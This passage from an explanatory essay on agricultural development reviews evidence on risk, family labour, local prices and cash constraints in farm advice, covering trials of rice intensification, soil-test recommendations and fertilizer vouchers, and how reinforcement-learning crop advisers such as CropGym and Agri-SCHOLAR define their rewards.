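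Two summaries of the experiment, both titled *Examining Underinvestment in Agriculture*, differ on the size of the increase. J-PAL's version gives $266, or 13%, while the version from Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA) gives $188, or 33%.

The benefit of the extra spending is less clear. The value of the harvest did not rise by more than spending did in any of the groups, and IPA notes that the profit depends on how family labour is valued. So the experiment shows that fear of a bad year held investment back, but not that uninsured farmers were missing out on large profits. An adviser that saw them spending little and urged them to spend more might have exposed them to more risk for no gain.

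### Fewer lost crops in Odisha

Advice can also reduce the harm of bad years. Ama Krushi, a free phone service in the Indian state of Odisha, sends farmers recorded messages and lets them record questions for agronomists to answer. It is not an AI adviser, but it does a similar job on a large scale. It cost $0.37 per farmer per year by the time the state government took it over. For *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (2025), Cole, Goldberg and colleagues recruited 13,675 rice farmers and offered the service to a randomly chosen half. They surveyed the first 5,204 recruits about their harvests over two years.

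Yield rose by just 1.7%, and the total harvest per farmer by 4.1%. In the second year, the researchers also asked about lost crops. Among farmers without the service, 61% had lost some of their rice and 21% had lost more than half. The service reduced the share who lost any rice by 4.9% and the share who lost more than half by 9.6%, so about two farmers in every hundred avoided a loss that large.

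Preventing severe losses for a few farmers barely changes the average yield. Suppose advice saves two farmers in a hundred from losing between half and all of their crop, and does nothing for the other 98. The average harvest rises by only 1% to 2%. A small gain for every farmer would produce the same figure, but it would matter much less to the families who would otherwise have had little to eat.

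The benefits depended on the kind of bad weather. In areas short of rain, severe losses fell by 21%. In areas where a river flooded early in the season, the service made almost no difference, probably because no advice could have saved the rice. Some advice was directly about risk, such as advice to wait for enough rain before sowing, choose seeds that tolerate drought or flooding, and protect crops before a cyclone.

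Farmers reported the losses themselves, and those who received advice may have described their harvests more favourably. Satellite estimates, which covered the full sample, showed a gain in yield in the first year but none in the second, the year of the survey on losses. But the satellite model was trained on few damaged plots, so it was poorly suited to detecting them. Two of the four researchers work for Precision Development, the non-profit that built the service, and a third sits on its board. The trial could not measure profits precisely enough to tell whether they rose.

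### When caution is a mistake

Protecting against bad years is often unnecessary, because the plan with the best average may also be the safest. In the planting-date simulation, days 57 and 72 were worse than the later dates on every measure, so an optimiser using only averages would have correctly rejected them. The Ama Krushi messages seem to have improved both average harvests and bad ones.

More fertilizer doesn't always mean more risk. Duflo and colleagues found that fertilizer added little risk in their western Kenyan trials. In three of the 12 Zambian districts, the simulated cautious farmer used more fertilizer than the one who cared only about average profit, though sometimes with a different type of seed. An adviser that assumed cautious farmers should use less fertilizer would have given them the wrong advice in those districts.

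Farmers can also misjudge risk. In Ghana, farmers' demand for insurance rose after they or someone they knew had received a payout, and fell among insured farmers after a season of good rain with no payout. Karlan and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of trust, since a payout shows that the insurer keeps its promises, and partly to farmers giving recent events too much weight. An AI adviser that asked a farmer how much risk she would accept might get a very different answer after a drought than after a good year.

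Economic theory also gives reason to doubt that great caution over small sums serves a farmer's interests. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), Matthew Rabin considered someone who would always refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich she was. If expected utility explained her refusal, she would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, which is absurd. A farmer who won't try a few dollars' worth of fertilizer in the corner of a field may therefore be making a mistake, or may have some other reason for refusing. But the argument is weaker for a household with no savings, because losing $100 could mean selling an animal or missing meals.

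Too much caution can also harm farmers. In Zambia, Gatti and colleagues estimate that farmers could reach an average of 6.75 tonnes per hectare without taking on more risk, compared with 8.84 tonnes if they maximised average profit. An adviser that always protected against the worst 20% of years could keep a family from ever earning enough to build savings, its best protection against a bad year.

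### Telling farmers the odds

An adviser could tell the farmer how much the results vary and let her decide how cautious to be. A trial in northern Nigeria is testing this with an AI chatbot in 240 villages and 1,680 maize-growing households. It follows the earlier Nigerian experiment in which farmers spent more on fertilizer when their recommendations came with information about how much returns vary.

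*AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) describes four groups of 60 villages. All the farmers can use a chatbot on the messaging app Telegram, which answers in the local language or English. In the first group, the chatbot recommends a fertilizer package and gives a single estimate of the return. In the other three, it also explains how harvests and prices could vary and what the farmer might earn in different scenarios.

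Farmers may not think to ask about risk, so two of the groups get extra help. One watches a short video about risk and the questions the chatbot can answer. The other plays a game in which farmers choose how much to invest in fertilizer, see how the season turns out, and are encouraged to ask the chatbot about the odds.

The trial runs from May 2026 to December 2027 and has no published results yet. Chamberlin and colleagues will measure fertilizer spending, yields and returns, as well as farmers' trust in the advice and sense of control over their decisions. Higher spending alone would not show that the fuller advice was better. A farmer who learns that she could lose her money one year in four, and so buys less fertilizer, may have made the right choice for her family.

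## Higher yields that cost more labour

Fertilizer advice may add little to a family's work. The Kenyan maize growers reported spending no more time weeding their fertilized plots, so the researchers could reasonably leave family labour out of their calculations. But some widely promoted ways to raise yields require few purchases but a lot of extra work. These methods will look almost free if an adviser counts only the harvest and the money spent.

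### What a day of work costs

The opportunity cost of a day's work is the value of the best thing the person could have done instead. If a woman could have earned $3 on a neighbour's farm, a day spent weeding her own field costs her $3, even though no money changes hands. If nobody is hiring, she may give up rest or time with her children, which have no market price but are still worth something to her.

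Suppose a new method adds ΔY kilograms to the harvest, changes spending on inputs by ΔC, and takes ΔL more days of family work. If grain is worth p a kilogram, the family earns this much for each extra day:

(pΔY − ΔC) / ΔL

A hypothetical method adds 600 kg of rice worth $0.30 a kilogram, saves $20 on seed and takes 40 extra days of family labour. Before counting that labour, the family gains $200, or $5 for each extra day. A trial that treats family labour as free would record a $200 gain for every family. But a family that gave up work paying $3 a day would gain only $80, and one that gave up work paying $6 a day would lose $40.

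Trials often leave out the cost of labour because seed and fertilizer are much easier to count. UC Davis' *Household-level Impacts of System of Rice Intensification (SRI) in Haiti* gives the difficulty of valuing labour in field trials as one reason the evidence is mixed on how SRI, a popular way of growing rice, affects incomes.

### The System of Rice Intensification

Henri de Laulanié, a French Jesuit priest and agronomist, developed the System of Rice Intensification, or SRI, in Madagascar in the 1980s. It has since spread to more than 50 countries. Farmers don't need a new variety or chemical fertilizer, but they have to change how they look after the plants, soil and water. Berkhout, Glover and Kuyvenhoven (2014), in *On-farm impact of the System of Rice Intensification (SRI)*, describe the main differences from conventional methods:

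| Task | Conventional method | SRI |
|---|---|---|
| Transplanting | Clumps of seedlings, 20 to 60 days old, planted close together | Single seedlings, ideally 8 to 15 days old, about 25 cm apart |
| Watering | Field often flooded until the crop matures | Soil moist but not flooded, sometimes with dry periods |
| Weeding | Flooding suppresses many weeds | About four rounds, by hand or with a rotary weeder |

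Transplanting and weeding take much of the extra time. Farmers handle far fewer seedlings but must plant each one carefully and at the right spacing. Weeds grow more easily once the field is no longer flooded. Managing the irrigation, spreading compost or manure, and bringing in the larger harvest also add work.

In *Raising Factor Productivity in Irrigated Rice Production*, SRI supporters Sato and Uphoff (2007) summarise 12,133 comparisons on farms in eastern Indonesia, in which SRI raised yields by an average of 78% and cut costs by 20%. Berkhout and colleagues caution that these comparisons may have involved different farmers with different soils and inputs. Even if the figures are right, they don't show what the families could have earned elsewhere.

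### More rice but no more income in Indonesia

*The System of Rice Intensification and its Impacts on Household Income* (Takahashi and Barrett, 2014) used a 2009 survey of 864 households in South Sulawesi, Indonesia, to study what families earned from all their work. SRI raised rice yields by an estimated 64%, according to the US broadcaster NPR, but household income did not rise. Family members had moved from other work to the rice fields, and the lost earnings cancelled out the gain from the rice. The researchers found no sign that children were missing school to help.

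Farmers had decided for themselves whether to use SRI, so those who used it may have had better land or more water to begin with. Takahashi and Barrett dealt with this through propensity score matching. JICA's *Impact Evaluation Report on Small Scale Irrigation Management Project (Indonesia)* (2010), which Takahashi co-wrote using what appears to be the same survey, sets out the steps:

1. A statistical model estimates the probability that a farmer would use SRI on each plot. It takes into account things like the plot's position on the irrigation canal, the number of workers in the family, and whether people who advise the farmer have used SRI.
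2. The researchers pair each SRI plot with a conventional plot that had almost the same probability, and drop plots with no close match.
3. They average the differences within the pairs.

Before matching, SRI plots yielded 2.55 tonnes per hectare more than other plots. After matching, the gap was 2.14 tonnes, with SRI plots averaging 5.50 tonnes and the others 3.37. Rice income per hectare was about twice as high on the SRI plots, but JICA did not subtract the cost of family labour. An adviser using this measure would have strongly recommended SRI to families who, on Takahashi and Barrett's figures, would have ended up no richer.

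Matching can only account for differences that the survey recorded. If the farmers who chose SRI were more skilful in ways the survey missed, the estimated yield gain is too high. The estimated effect on income could be too low. A farmer who can't find outside work has more time for SRI but would have earned little outside income anyway, so the missing wages might not be due to SRI. Takahashi and Barrett tested whether hidden differences might have affected their results, but a one-year survey can't show what the same families earned before they changed methods.

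The extra hours also look too few to explain the missing income. JICA found 58 more hours of family labour with SRI using one matching method, and no clear difference using the other. The first method put the gain in rice income at 2.9 million rupiah per hectare, or about 25,000 rupiah for each extra hour on a typical SRI plot of half a hectare. At that rate, sixteen eight-hour days would have earned more than the district's annual output per person in 2004, which means few families could have been giving up work that paid as well.

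One possible explanation is that outside work isn't available an hour at a time. Someone who has to keep going back to check the water may be unable to take a job in another town, and so lose far more paid time than they spend in the field. The estimate of household income may also have been too imprecise to detect a real gain.

Only 18% of the farmers who had tried SRI had given it up by the time of the survey, and families may have had reasons other than money to continue. Shelley's *Demystifying a rice revolution* cites Takahashi and Barrett's suggestion that farmers may prefer to work on their own land, avoid travel, or be near their children. A family with the same income and a parent at home could well be better off. But the share who gave up may be higher than 18%, because JICA's researchers were told that about 70% of farmers in the irrigation scheme used SRI and then had trouble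 finding them.

### Higher profits in Bangladesh

Barrett later worked with BRAC, a non-governmental organisation, on a large experiment in Bangladesh that gave a more encouraging result. *Experimental Evidence on Adoption and Impact of the System of Rice Intensification* (Barrett, Islam and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 5,486 farmers in 182 villages. BRAC offered some farmers in 120 randomly chosen villages a day of training in SRI, and repeated the training in half of those villages the next year. The other 62 villages received no training.

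After two years, yields were 14% to 17% higher in the villages with training, costs 13% to 16% higher, and profits 21% to 34% higher. The costs include the family's own work, valued at the usual local wage of a little over $4 a day. Families put more labour into their rice, but at that wage the extra harvest was worth more than the extra work. They also tended to report better savings, food security and satisfaction with life.

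It is less clear that SRI caused these gains. In the second year, 38% of the farmers trained once and 53% of those trained twice were using it, mostly on only part of their land. Yields and profits rose by similar amounts among untrained farmers in the same villages, though only about 10% of them were using SRI. For SRI to explain the whole gain among untrained farmers in villages with one year of training, it would have had to raise its users' yields by 148%, which is hard to believe.

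Barrett and colleagues found no significant change in local wages or rice prices that could explain this. They suggest that the training may have taught something useful even to farmers who decided against SRI, but they couldn't test the idea. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the training benefited farmers, but weaker evidence that the extra work of SRI did.

### Where SRI saves labour

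Norman Uphoff, a professor at Cornell and SRI's best-known advocate, told NPR that the Indonesian result was not typical. He said that SRI saves labour for farmers in China and India, because they already spend a lot of time in their rice fields. Elsewhere, he said, SRI is only "initially labor-intensive", because farmers get faster with practice.

The evidence on how much labour the System of Rice Intensification (SRI) needs is mixed. Berkhout and colleagues criticise a frequently cited study from West Bengal that reported lower labour use. Its sample was not random, it did not explain how labour was calculated, and it found that harvesting took less work even though there was more rice to harvest. In Madagascar, farmers' output per day of work rose with experience, but this may be partly because the farmers with the lowest output gave up SRI. In Cambodia, SRI plots still needed a lot of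 labour, especially for transplanting.

Gathorne-Hardy, Reddy and colleagues (2016), in *System of Rice Intensification provides environmental and economic gains*, found that the system benefited farmers in Andhra Pradesh, India, but at the expense of landless labourers, who earn their living from weeding and transplanting and can lose work when farmers need less labour.

These results may all be broadly right for the places they describe, because much depends on how farmers grew rice before. *Is the System of Rice Intensification (SRI) pro poor?* (Graf and Oya, 2021) covers 857 farming households in Ghana, Benin and Mali, where the alternative to transplanting is often to scatter seed directly on the field. For these farmers, transplanting is a new job when they are already short of labour, while farmers who have always transplanted take on less extra work. Better-off West African farmers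 could hire people for the extra work, which gave labourers more bargaining power over their wages.

Access to other jobs also matters. UC Davis (2017) says that many people work for wages where the Indonesian study was done. This could help explain why its results differ from those of the Bangladeshi study, because the two measured different things. Suppose a man gives up a $6-a-day job in town to grow rice, and a researcher values his time at the village farm wage of $4 a day. If the extra rice earns him $5 a day, the farm shows a profit but his family has less money.

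The two studies may also have covered different amounts of work. BRAC recommended planting seedlings about 20 days old, one or two at a time, and the researchers counted farmers as using SRI if they followed at least three of six practices on one plot. Results can also differ because of the price of rice. *Improving welfare through climate-friendly agriculture* (2015) found that SRI raised yields for African farmers who depended on rain, but whether it was profitable depended on the price they received.

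### Less ploughing and more weeding

Conservation agriculture can shift work from one family member to another. To protect the soil and eventually raise yields, farmers disturb the soil as little as possible, leave stalks and leaves on the field as mulch, and rotate or mix their crops. They save the time they would have spent ploughing, but because ploughing kills weeds, they usually have to weed more unless they use herbicide.

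In *Conservation agriculture and smallholder farming in Africa*, Giller, Witter and colleagues (2009) questioned whether conservation agriculture suited most African smallholders. According to an extract on labour in ACT Africa's *Which Principles Of Conservation Agriculture Contribute To The Desired Effects?*, men usually do the hand tillage or plough with oxen, while women do most of the hand weeding. Giller and colleagues thought that without herbicide, which most smallholders don't use, conservation agriculture was unlikely to save much labour overall in the short term and could leave women with more work. They thought savings were possible in the longer term with herbicide.

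Supporters of conservation agriculture argue that weeds become less of a problem after a few years if farmers keep them from seeding and cover the soil with enough mulch. That may be true on farms with plenty of crop residue. But Giller and colleagues pointed out that many African smallholders harvest little and need the stalks to feed their animals. Even if the weeds do decline, a woman still has to do the extra weeding in the first few seasons.

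Herbicide would spare her much of this work, if the family could afford it, but it can take paid work away from poorer neighbours. Wageningen University's *Conservation Agriculture* summarises later research by Bouwman, Andersson and Giller in rural Malawi, where weeding other people's fields is one of the main ways poor families get through the hungry months before harvest. A farmer who switches to herbicide no longer needs to hire them.

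Men sometimes do the extra weeding, so an adviser can't assume that women will. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, many men reportedly took over the job when SRI replaced hand weeding with a mechanical weeder. In JICA's estimate for South Sulawesi, men did 46 of the 58 extra hours.

### The wage, the season and whose time it is

A family's labour costs can rise even when the total number of days worked stays the same. Suppose conservation agriculture saves a husband ten days of ploughing at a quiet time of year, when he could earn only $1 a day elsewhere, but adds ten days of weeding for his wife at the busiest time, when she could earn $3 a day. An adviser that counted only days would find no change, but the family would lose $20 worth of time.

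To count labour properly, an adviser needs an estimate of the extra days for each person in each part of the season, and of what each of those days is worth:

cost of labour = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Here d₁ is the number of extra days one person works in one period, w₁ is the value of that person's day at that time, and so on. Days saved count as negative. The local farm wage is a reasonable starting point for w, but it is too low for someone with a better-paid job in town and may be too high for someone who can't find work.

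A family also has a limited amount of labour at each point in the season, and spare time in another month can't make up for a shortage. Two adults who work every day have 28 days of labour in a fortnight. If weeding already takes 20 of them and a new method adds 12, they are four days short. They would have to hire help just when everyone else wants it, or let some of the weeds grow.

The person who asks for advice may not be the one who does the extra work. All the farmers who answered the Bangladeshi survey were men, and if only the husband talks to an AI adviser, the adviser could easily undervalue his wife's time. It could at least tell him that a method is likely to earn about $5 for each extra day of work, that most of those days fall in the month after transplanting, and that his wife should have a say if she would do the weeding.

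## Local soils, prices and cash

Soils, prices, savings and the value of a day's work differ between families. A blanket recommendation can't take account of these differences because it is the same for every farmer in a region. In northern Nigeria, for example, the standard advice to maize growers is 120 kg of nitrogen, 60 kg of phosphate and 60 kg of potash per hectare. Even if officials chose such a rate to maximise profit instead of yield, it would be wrong for many farmers.

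### One rate for every farm

The most profitable rate on the invented field was 50 kg of nitrogen per hectare, with nitrogen at $3 a kilogram and maize at $0.20. Suppose an extension service recommends 50 kg to everyone in the district. The table compares four farms in that district, with amounts per hectare.

| Farm | Cost of nitrogen ($/kg) | Value of maize ($/kg) | Best rate | Profit at best rate | Profit at 50 kg |
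|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near town | 3.00 | 0.20 | 50 kg | $75 | $75 |
| Near town, soil responds half as well | 3.00 | 0.20 | 0 kg | $0 | −$38 |
| Remote, sells maize | 3.50 | 0.16 | 27 kg | $18 | $5 |
| Remote, buys maize | 3.50 | 0.25 | 53 kg | $107 | $106 |

The soil on the second farm might be too acid, or short of some other nutrient. The remote farmers pay more for fertilizer because of transport, and those with maize to sell get a lower price because the trader has to carry it to town. But a remote family that has to buy maize at the higher village price should use slightly more fertilizer than the farm near town.

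If the trip to the shop costs $20 in fares and lost work, the remote family that sells maize would lose money by buying fertilizer, since the most it could earn is $18. Sharing a trip with neighbours might still be worthwhile. If the same family has to borrow and needs a 40% return to cover the cost, its best application rate is zero even if someone brings the fertilizer to the door.

A site-specific recommendation is fitted to one farm or field. A soil test might identify the problem on the second farm, but it would not show how the other three differ from one another.

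### High returns, far from the shop

Access to a shop helps explain why many Kenyan farmers did not plant hybrid maize, even though it had greatly raised yields on research stations. *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (Suri, 2009), a working paper that became an *Econometrica* article in 2011, used surveys of about 1,200 households, mainly from 1997 and 2004. Overall use of hybrids barely changed between those years, but at least 30% of households started or stopped planting them. About 90% had planted hybrids at some point, so ignorance is unlikely to be the explanation.

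Users and non-users may differ in land or skill, and some farmers may gain more from hybrids than others. Suri allowed for both. In simplified form, the model for farmer i is:

log yield = aᵢ + bᵢh + effects of inputs and rainfall + chance

Here h is 1 if she plants hybrid maize and 0 if she doesn't, aᵢ reflects her yield without hybrids, and bᵢ is her gain from planting them. Suri used each household's history of planting hybrids to estimate how these gains varied.

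The average gain from planting hybrids was about 60%, but it varied greatly across three groups. Farmers who always planted hybrids had fairly high gains. Those who switched gained almost nothing, so a small change in cost or availability could plausibly have changed their choice. Farmers who never planted hybrids in the survey years, roughly a fifth of the sample, had the largest estimated gains, about 150%.

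These farmers tended to live further from fertilizer sellers and roads. Almost all purchased seed came from one company, which charged the same price nationwide, so shops had little reason to open in remote areas, where they couldn't charge more to cover their costs. The estimates leave out the cost of reaching a shop, and once Suri considered that cost, farmers' decisions looked mostly sensible.

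Suri estimated the 150% gain from patterns among other farmers, because the surveys had no record of these farmers growing hybrids. The results were clear mainly when Suri left out two of the 22 districts, both with many adult deaths. Access to credit did not explain who used hybrids, but families who expected a refusal may never have applied for a loan.

An AI adviser that had data on soils but not on shops could easily rank these farmers as having the most to gain, and keep recommending seed that cost them too much to fetch.

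### What tailoring adds

The Nigerian fertilizer trial by Oyinbo and colleagues covered 792 households in 99 villages. Extension agents used Nutrient Expert, a decision-support tool that runs on a phone or tablet. They entered each plot's past yields and fertilizer use, the colour and texture of its soil, recent droughts or floods, and local prices. The tool estimated how the maize would respond to each nutrient, set the amounts, and found the cheapest local fertilizers that would supply them. The agent then explained the advice and left a printed copy in the local language.

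The researchers randomly divided the villages into three equal groups. One received the blanket recommendation. Another received site-specific advice with one estimate of the return, based on maize prices before planting. The third also saw what the return would be at low, medium and high prices, taken from eight or nine years of local records. The table compares the two groups that received site-specific advice with the blanket group after two years, per hectare.

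| Outcome | Average in blanket group before the trial | Site-specific advice | Site-specific advice with a range of prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrients applied | 102 kg | +3 kg | +15 kg |
| Maize yield | 2.13 tonnes | +0.19 tonnes | +0.37 tonnes |
| Net return, counting family labour as a cost | $486 | +$24 | +$68 |

The increases of 3 kg and $24 could easily be due to chance. The other gains are clearer but still small compared with what the tool recommended. Farmers in the third group would have needed about 148 kg more nutrients per hectare to follow their recommendations in the second year, so they closed only about a tenth of that gap.

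Farmers who received a single estimate harvested more maize without using noticeably more fertilizer. They changed how they applied it, with more of them placing it next to individual plants, applying some at sowing, and splitting the nitrogen into several doses. The blanket group did not receive advice on timing and placement, which was the same for every farm that got it. The average site-specific recommendation in the first year was almost identical to the blanket one, at 129 kg of nitrogen, 57 kg of phosphate and 56 kg of potash. Much of the gain may therefore have come from good general advice, and the trial can't show how much came from tailoring the amounts to each farm.

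*Autonomy and Specificity in Agricultural Technology Adoption* (Corral, Giné and colleagues, 2020) reports a more direct test, an experiment in the Mexican state of Tlaxcala. The researchers analysed the soil of 678 maize farmers and gave some farmers recommendations based on their own plot and others recommendations based on the average soil in their locality. Differences between localities accounted for only 11% of the variation in soil nitrogen and about a fifth of that in phosphorus and potassium, so plot-level advice should have had a large advantage.

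Plot-level advice made no clear difference compared with averaged advice. Among farmers who also received a grant for the recommended inputs, yields were higher than in the control group by 0.40 tonnes per hectare with plot-level advice and by 0.28 with averaged advice. The gap between the two could be due to chance. Farmers with plot-level advice adopted slightly fewer of the recommended practices than those with averaged advice.

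Cost may have put some farmers off. Suppose one plot lacks 20 kg of a nutrient and the plot next door has 20 kg too much. With separate tests, one farmer should buy 20 kg and the other none. Averaged together, the two soils show no shortage, so neither farmer would buy any. Plot-level recommendations therefore tended to include more fertilizer, and a typical farmer had to add about 700 pesos of her own money to the grant, compared with 400 for averaged advice.

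The tests may also have been too imprecise to help. *Soil tests, vouchers, and the limits of site-specific fertilizer recommendations* (Assefa, Atkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites Schut and Giller's argument that soil varies too much within a field, and tests contain too much error, for advice to be really specific to that field.

If most farms have the same problem, a better blanket recommendation could be nearly as good as testing each field. In Morogoro, Tanzania, soil tests led to a recommendation of ammonium sulphate for 95% of farmers, according to UC Davis' *Increasing Maize Yields with Soil Testing and Subsidies in Tanzania*. The government's advice was more than 20 years old and did not include that fertiliser. Updating the advice would have been much cheaper than testing every field.

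### Personal inputs, same aim

All the Mexican recommendations had the same target of 4.5 tonnes of maize per hectare. Corral and colleagues acknowledge that in theory the target should maximise profit. They chose 4.5 tonnes because the fertilizer it required would cost about as much as farmers were already spending on average. That kept the advice affordable for a typical farmer, but farmers whose soil needed far more fertilizer to reach 4.5 tonnes had the same target. The target also assumed normal rain, but there was a drought that year and the control group averaged 2.36 tonnes.

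The soil tests personalised the calculation's inputs but not its aim. In the earlier notation, if s describes a farmer's field, a site-specific adviser chooses the action a that maximises M(a, s), where M is the adviser's metric. Better information about s helps the adviser maximise M more accurately. To serve the farmer, the adviser would have to maximise G(a, s), and G can differ between two households with identical fields.

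Suppose M is yield and, in the invented example, a soil test shows that the farmer's plot already supplies 30 kg of nitrogen. The rate that maximises her yield then falls from 100 to 70 kg. Compared with a blanket recommendation of 100 kg, the tailored advice saves her at least $90 on nitrogen that would not have raised her yield. But the 70 kg costs $210 and adds only $147 worth of maize, leaving her $63 worse off than if she had used no fertilizer. Her most profitable rate is 20 kg, which would earn her $12.

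Nutrient Expert accounts for prices, so it comes closer to what a farmer wants than a tool based only on yield. But the information that Oyinbo and colleagues list does not include a family's savings or the worst harvest it could cope with, so two neighbours with the same soil and farming history would get the same recommendation whatever their finances.

### Farmers who depart from personal advice

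Farmers often change even highly personalised advice. At a plant clinic, a farmer describes a sick crop or brings in a sample, and an adviser diagnoses the problem and suggests what to do. Tambo and Matimelo, in *An act of defiance?*, compared the advice that 420 farmers received at Zambian clinics with what they did afterwards. The clinics recommended integrated pest management, which combines several ways of controlling pests and aims to limit pesticide use.

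More than 80% of the farmers ignored the advice, followed only part of it, or added other practices. Those who ignored it had estimated maize yields 82% lower than those who followed it exactly. Farmers who followed it exactly also gained more than twice as much as those who followed only part of it or added to it.

Taken literally, the 82% figure implies that a farmer could harvest more than five times as much maize by following the advice, which is hard to believe. Farmers chose how much of it to follow, and those who followed all of it may have had more money, more help or less serious pests. We also can't judge from yields alone whether the other farmers made a mistake, because yields don't account for what the treatments cost.

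Farmers who depart from advice do not necessarily reject it. *Do farmers adopt advice on good pesticide practices?*, which covers maize and tomato growers, reports that clinic users' practices matched the recommendations in over 80% of cases. The cost of inputs and a lack of money explained some of the exceptions. These results may be compatible with the Zambian ones, since a farmer with an independent 80% chance of following each of five recommendations has only a 33% chance of following all five.

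The Mexican experiment suggests that letting farmers depart from advice can make them more likely to follow it later. Some farmers received a grant of 2,000 pesos, about $150, that they could spend only on recommended inputs. Others with the same averaged soil advice could spend the grant on anything the dealer sold. Both groups adopted the recommended practices at about the same rate during the experiment. Two years later, control farmers were using an average of 0.42 new practices out of six. Farmers who had received the restricted grant were using 0.33 more practices than the control farmers, and those who had received the flexible grant were using 0.78 more.

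*Autonomy and Technology Adoption* (Bushong, Corral and colleagues, 2020), a revised version of the paper, adds a laboratory experiment with similar results and suggests that people remember advice better when they are free to choose. This is encouraging for farmers who value their independence, but it doesn't prove that the practices were profitable. The farmers' profit gains during the experiment were too uncertain to establish, and Corral and colleagues did not count unpaid family labour as a cost.

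### Would cash do more than advice?

Many farmers, like the one who couldn't afford the armyworm spray, could not have followed even perfect advice. If lack of information was never their main problem, governments might help them more with cash, insurance or roads than with advice.

A trial in Malawi supports this view. Assefa and colleagues randomly assigned 113 villages, with 2,034 households, to receive soil-test advice, the same advice with a fertilizer voucher worth about $100, or neither. Advice alone changed nothing they measured, including fertilizer use and yields. Farmers who also got the voucher used about 30 kg more fertilizer on the tested plot. Their maize yields rose by about a third according to the paper's abstract, while its introduction reports a 19% increase in total production.

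The soil test apparently had little to do with this. Whatever their test recommended, farmers spent their vouchers mostly on equal amounts of urea and a standard mixed fertilizer, the combination in the government's subsidy package. Hardly any bought the recommended potassium or lime. No group got a voucher without advice, so the trial can't rule out some benefit from the test, but a voucher alone would probably have had much the same effect.

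In Tanzania, farmers needed both money and advice. UC Davis describes a trial in 47 villages where fewer than 1% of farmers had used any fertilizer. Neither soil-test advice nor a voucher had a noticeable effect on yields on its own. Among farmers who received only a voucher, which they could exchange for cash, 31% bought fertilizer, mostly urea. Among those who received both advice and a voucher, 92% bought fertilizer, and this group avoided the fall in yields that the other groups suffered in a drought.

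The Malawian farmers already had preferred fertilizers and most of the Tanzanian farmers did not, which might explain the difference. The difference could also depend on what local shops stocked. The Tanzanian gains did not last, and Hope Michelson, one of the researchers, later said that farmers whose yields had risen stopped using fertilizer after the vouchers ended.

Money can also work for reasons other than making inputs affordable. In Mexico, only 7% of farmers with advice but no grant bought the first package of recommended fertilizer, compared with 90% of those who also had a fixed grant. The recommended fertilizers cost about as much in total as farmers already spent, so Corral and colleagues think the grant mainly encouraged farmers to try something new. In Ghana, insurance raised farm spending more than cash did, so a voucher might not have dealt with the main obstacle there.

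Sometimes the obstacle is distance from sellers. Assefa and colleagues cite another trial in Malawi in which cash led to much more investment when sellers also held fairs near the villages. For the remote Kenyan farmers, a nearby seed shop might do more than any advice. But reaching them could be expensive, and Suri lacked the data to tell whether the gains would justify the cost.

Cost is also the best argument for advice. In Malawi, at local farm prices, the extra maize was worth less than the $100 voucher, although farmers still gained because they spent less of their own money on fertilizer. In Nigeria, the fuller advice raised net returns by $68 per hectare without any grant, though someone had to pay for the agents' visits. Farmers don't need cash to follow advice to use less of an input. Assefa and colleagues cite a study in Bangladesh in which simple rules and a leaf colour chart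 helped farmers use 8% less urea without lowering yields.

But poorer farmers may benefit less from advice that requires spending. In the Nigerian trial, only farmers in the wealthier half of the sample clearly increased their fertilizer use. An AI adviser could ask how much cash a farmer has. On the original invented field, the 50 kg of nitrogen that would maximise profit costs $150. A farmer with $60 could buy 20 kg and still earn $48.

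## What present AI advisers are built to optimise

The designers of current AI advisers mostly leave the farmer's cash out of their calculations. Some now optimise a version of profit instead of yield. Others score a chatbot by how closely its answers match those of experts. The people who choose these measures are mostly researchers and agronomists, not farmers.

### Learning to fertilize in a simulator

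In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a score for the results, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. The formula for the score is called the reward function.

Overweg, Berghuijs and Athanasiadis (2021), in *CropGym*, described an early example for farming. Each week, the software decides how much nitrogen to put on a simulated field of Dutch winter wheat. If f(x) is the extra grain from x kilograms of fertilizer, the reward for the season is:

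f(x) − βx

The designers choose β, the number of kilograms of wheat to subtract for each kilogram of fertilizer. Overweg and colleagues noted that a β of about 1 would match a Dutch farmer's finances, because wheat and fertilizer cost about the same per kilogram. They set it at 10 to reduce pollution.

On the invented field from earlier, if a kilogram of nitrogen cost what a kilogram of maize sells for, the farmer would earn most by using 97 kg of nitrogen. A β of 10 gives 67 kg, which would lose her the value of 135 kg of maize per hectare. But in the original version of that field, nitrogen costs 15 times as much as maize and the most profitable rate is 50 kg, so the same penalty, designed to protect Dutch rivers, would lead her to buy too much fertilizer.

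The trained software scored higher than the standard Dutch fertilizer schedule in three of four test seasons. Because the score used a β of 10, this doesn't show that a farmer would have earned more. Overweg and colleagues also recognised that farmers like to skip an application to save time, but they didn't include the time saved in the reward.

In *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used prices to set the reward. The main version added $0.158 per kilogram of maize and subtracted $0.79 per kilogram of nitrogen and $1.10 per millimetre of irrigation. They also trained versions with free water, free nitrogen, nitrogen at double the price, or a heavy penalty on nitrate washing out of the soil.

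In simulations of Florida and Spain, the software earned over 45% more than a standard plan. But each simulation used a single year's weather, so the software never had to plan for different weather. None of the five rewards included labour.

### Agri-SCHOLAR's version of profit

Agri-SCHOLAR, a system developed mainly at the Indian Institute of Science, adds a language model to this approach. Charan, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Agri-SCHOLAR*, presented it in October 2026, a few months after an earlier system of theirs that maximised yield alone. It advises on urea and irrigation for maize, and repeats these steps every week:

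1. It combines the weather so far, a seven-day forecast, and records from the most similar past year to fill in the rest of the season.
2. A language model reads farming guidance and sets limits on how much fertilizer and water would be sensible at this stage of the crop.
3. An optimiser tries different plans within those limits and runs each one through APSIM, a widely used crop simulator.
4. The system issues this week's action from the highest-scoring plan and discards the rest.

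The score for each plan is:

value of the grain − cost of fertilizer, water and labour − environmental charges

The environmental charges are the researchers' estimates of the cost of damage such as nitrogen washing out of the soil or the soil losing carbon. Charan and colleagues call the result "net profit", but a farmer doesn't pay these charges in cash.

In simulations of 11 seasons, from 2015 to 2025, Agri-SCHOLAR beat the official package of advice every season at both an irrigated site and a rainfed site in South Asia. Average yields rose by 15.2% at the irrigated site and 22.4% at the rainfed one, and net profit by 17.2% and 22.8%.

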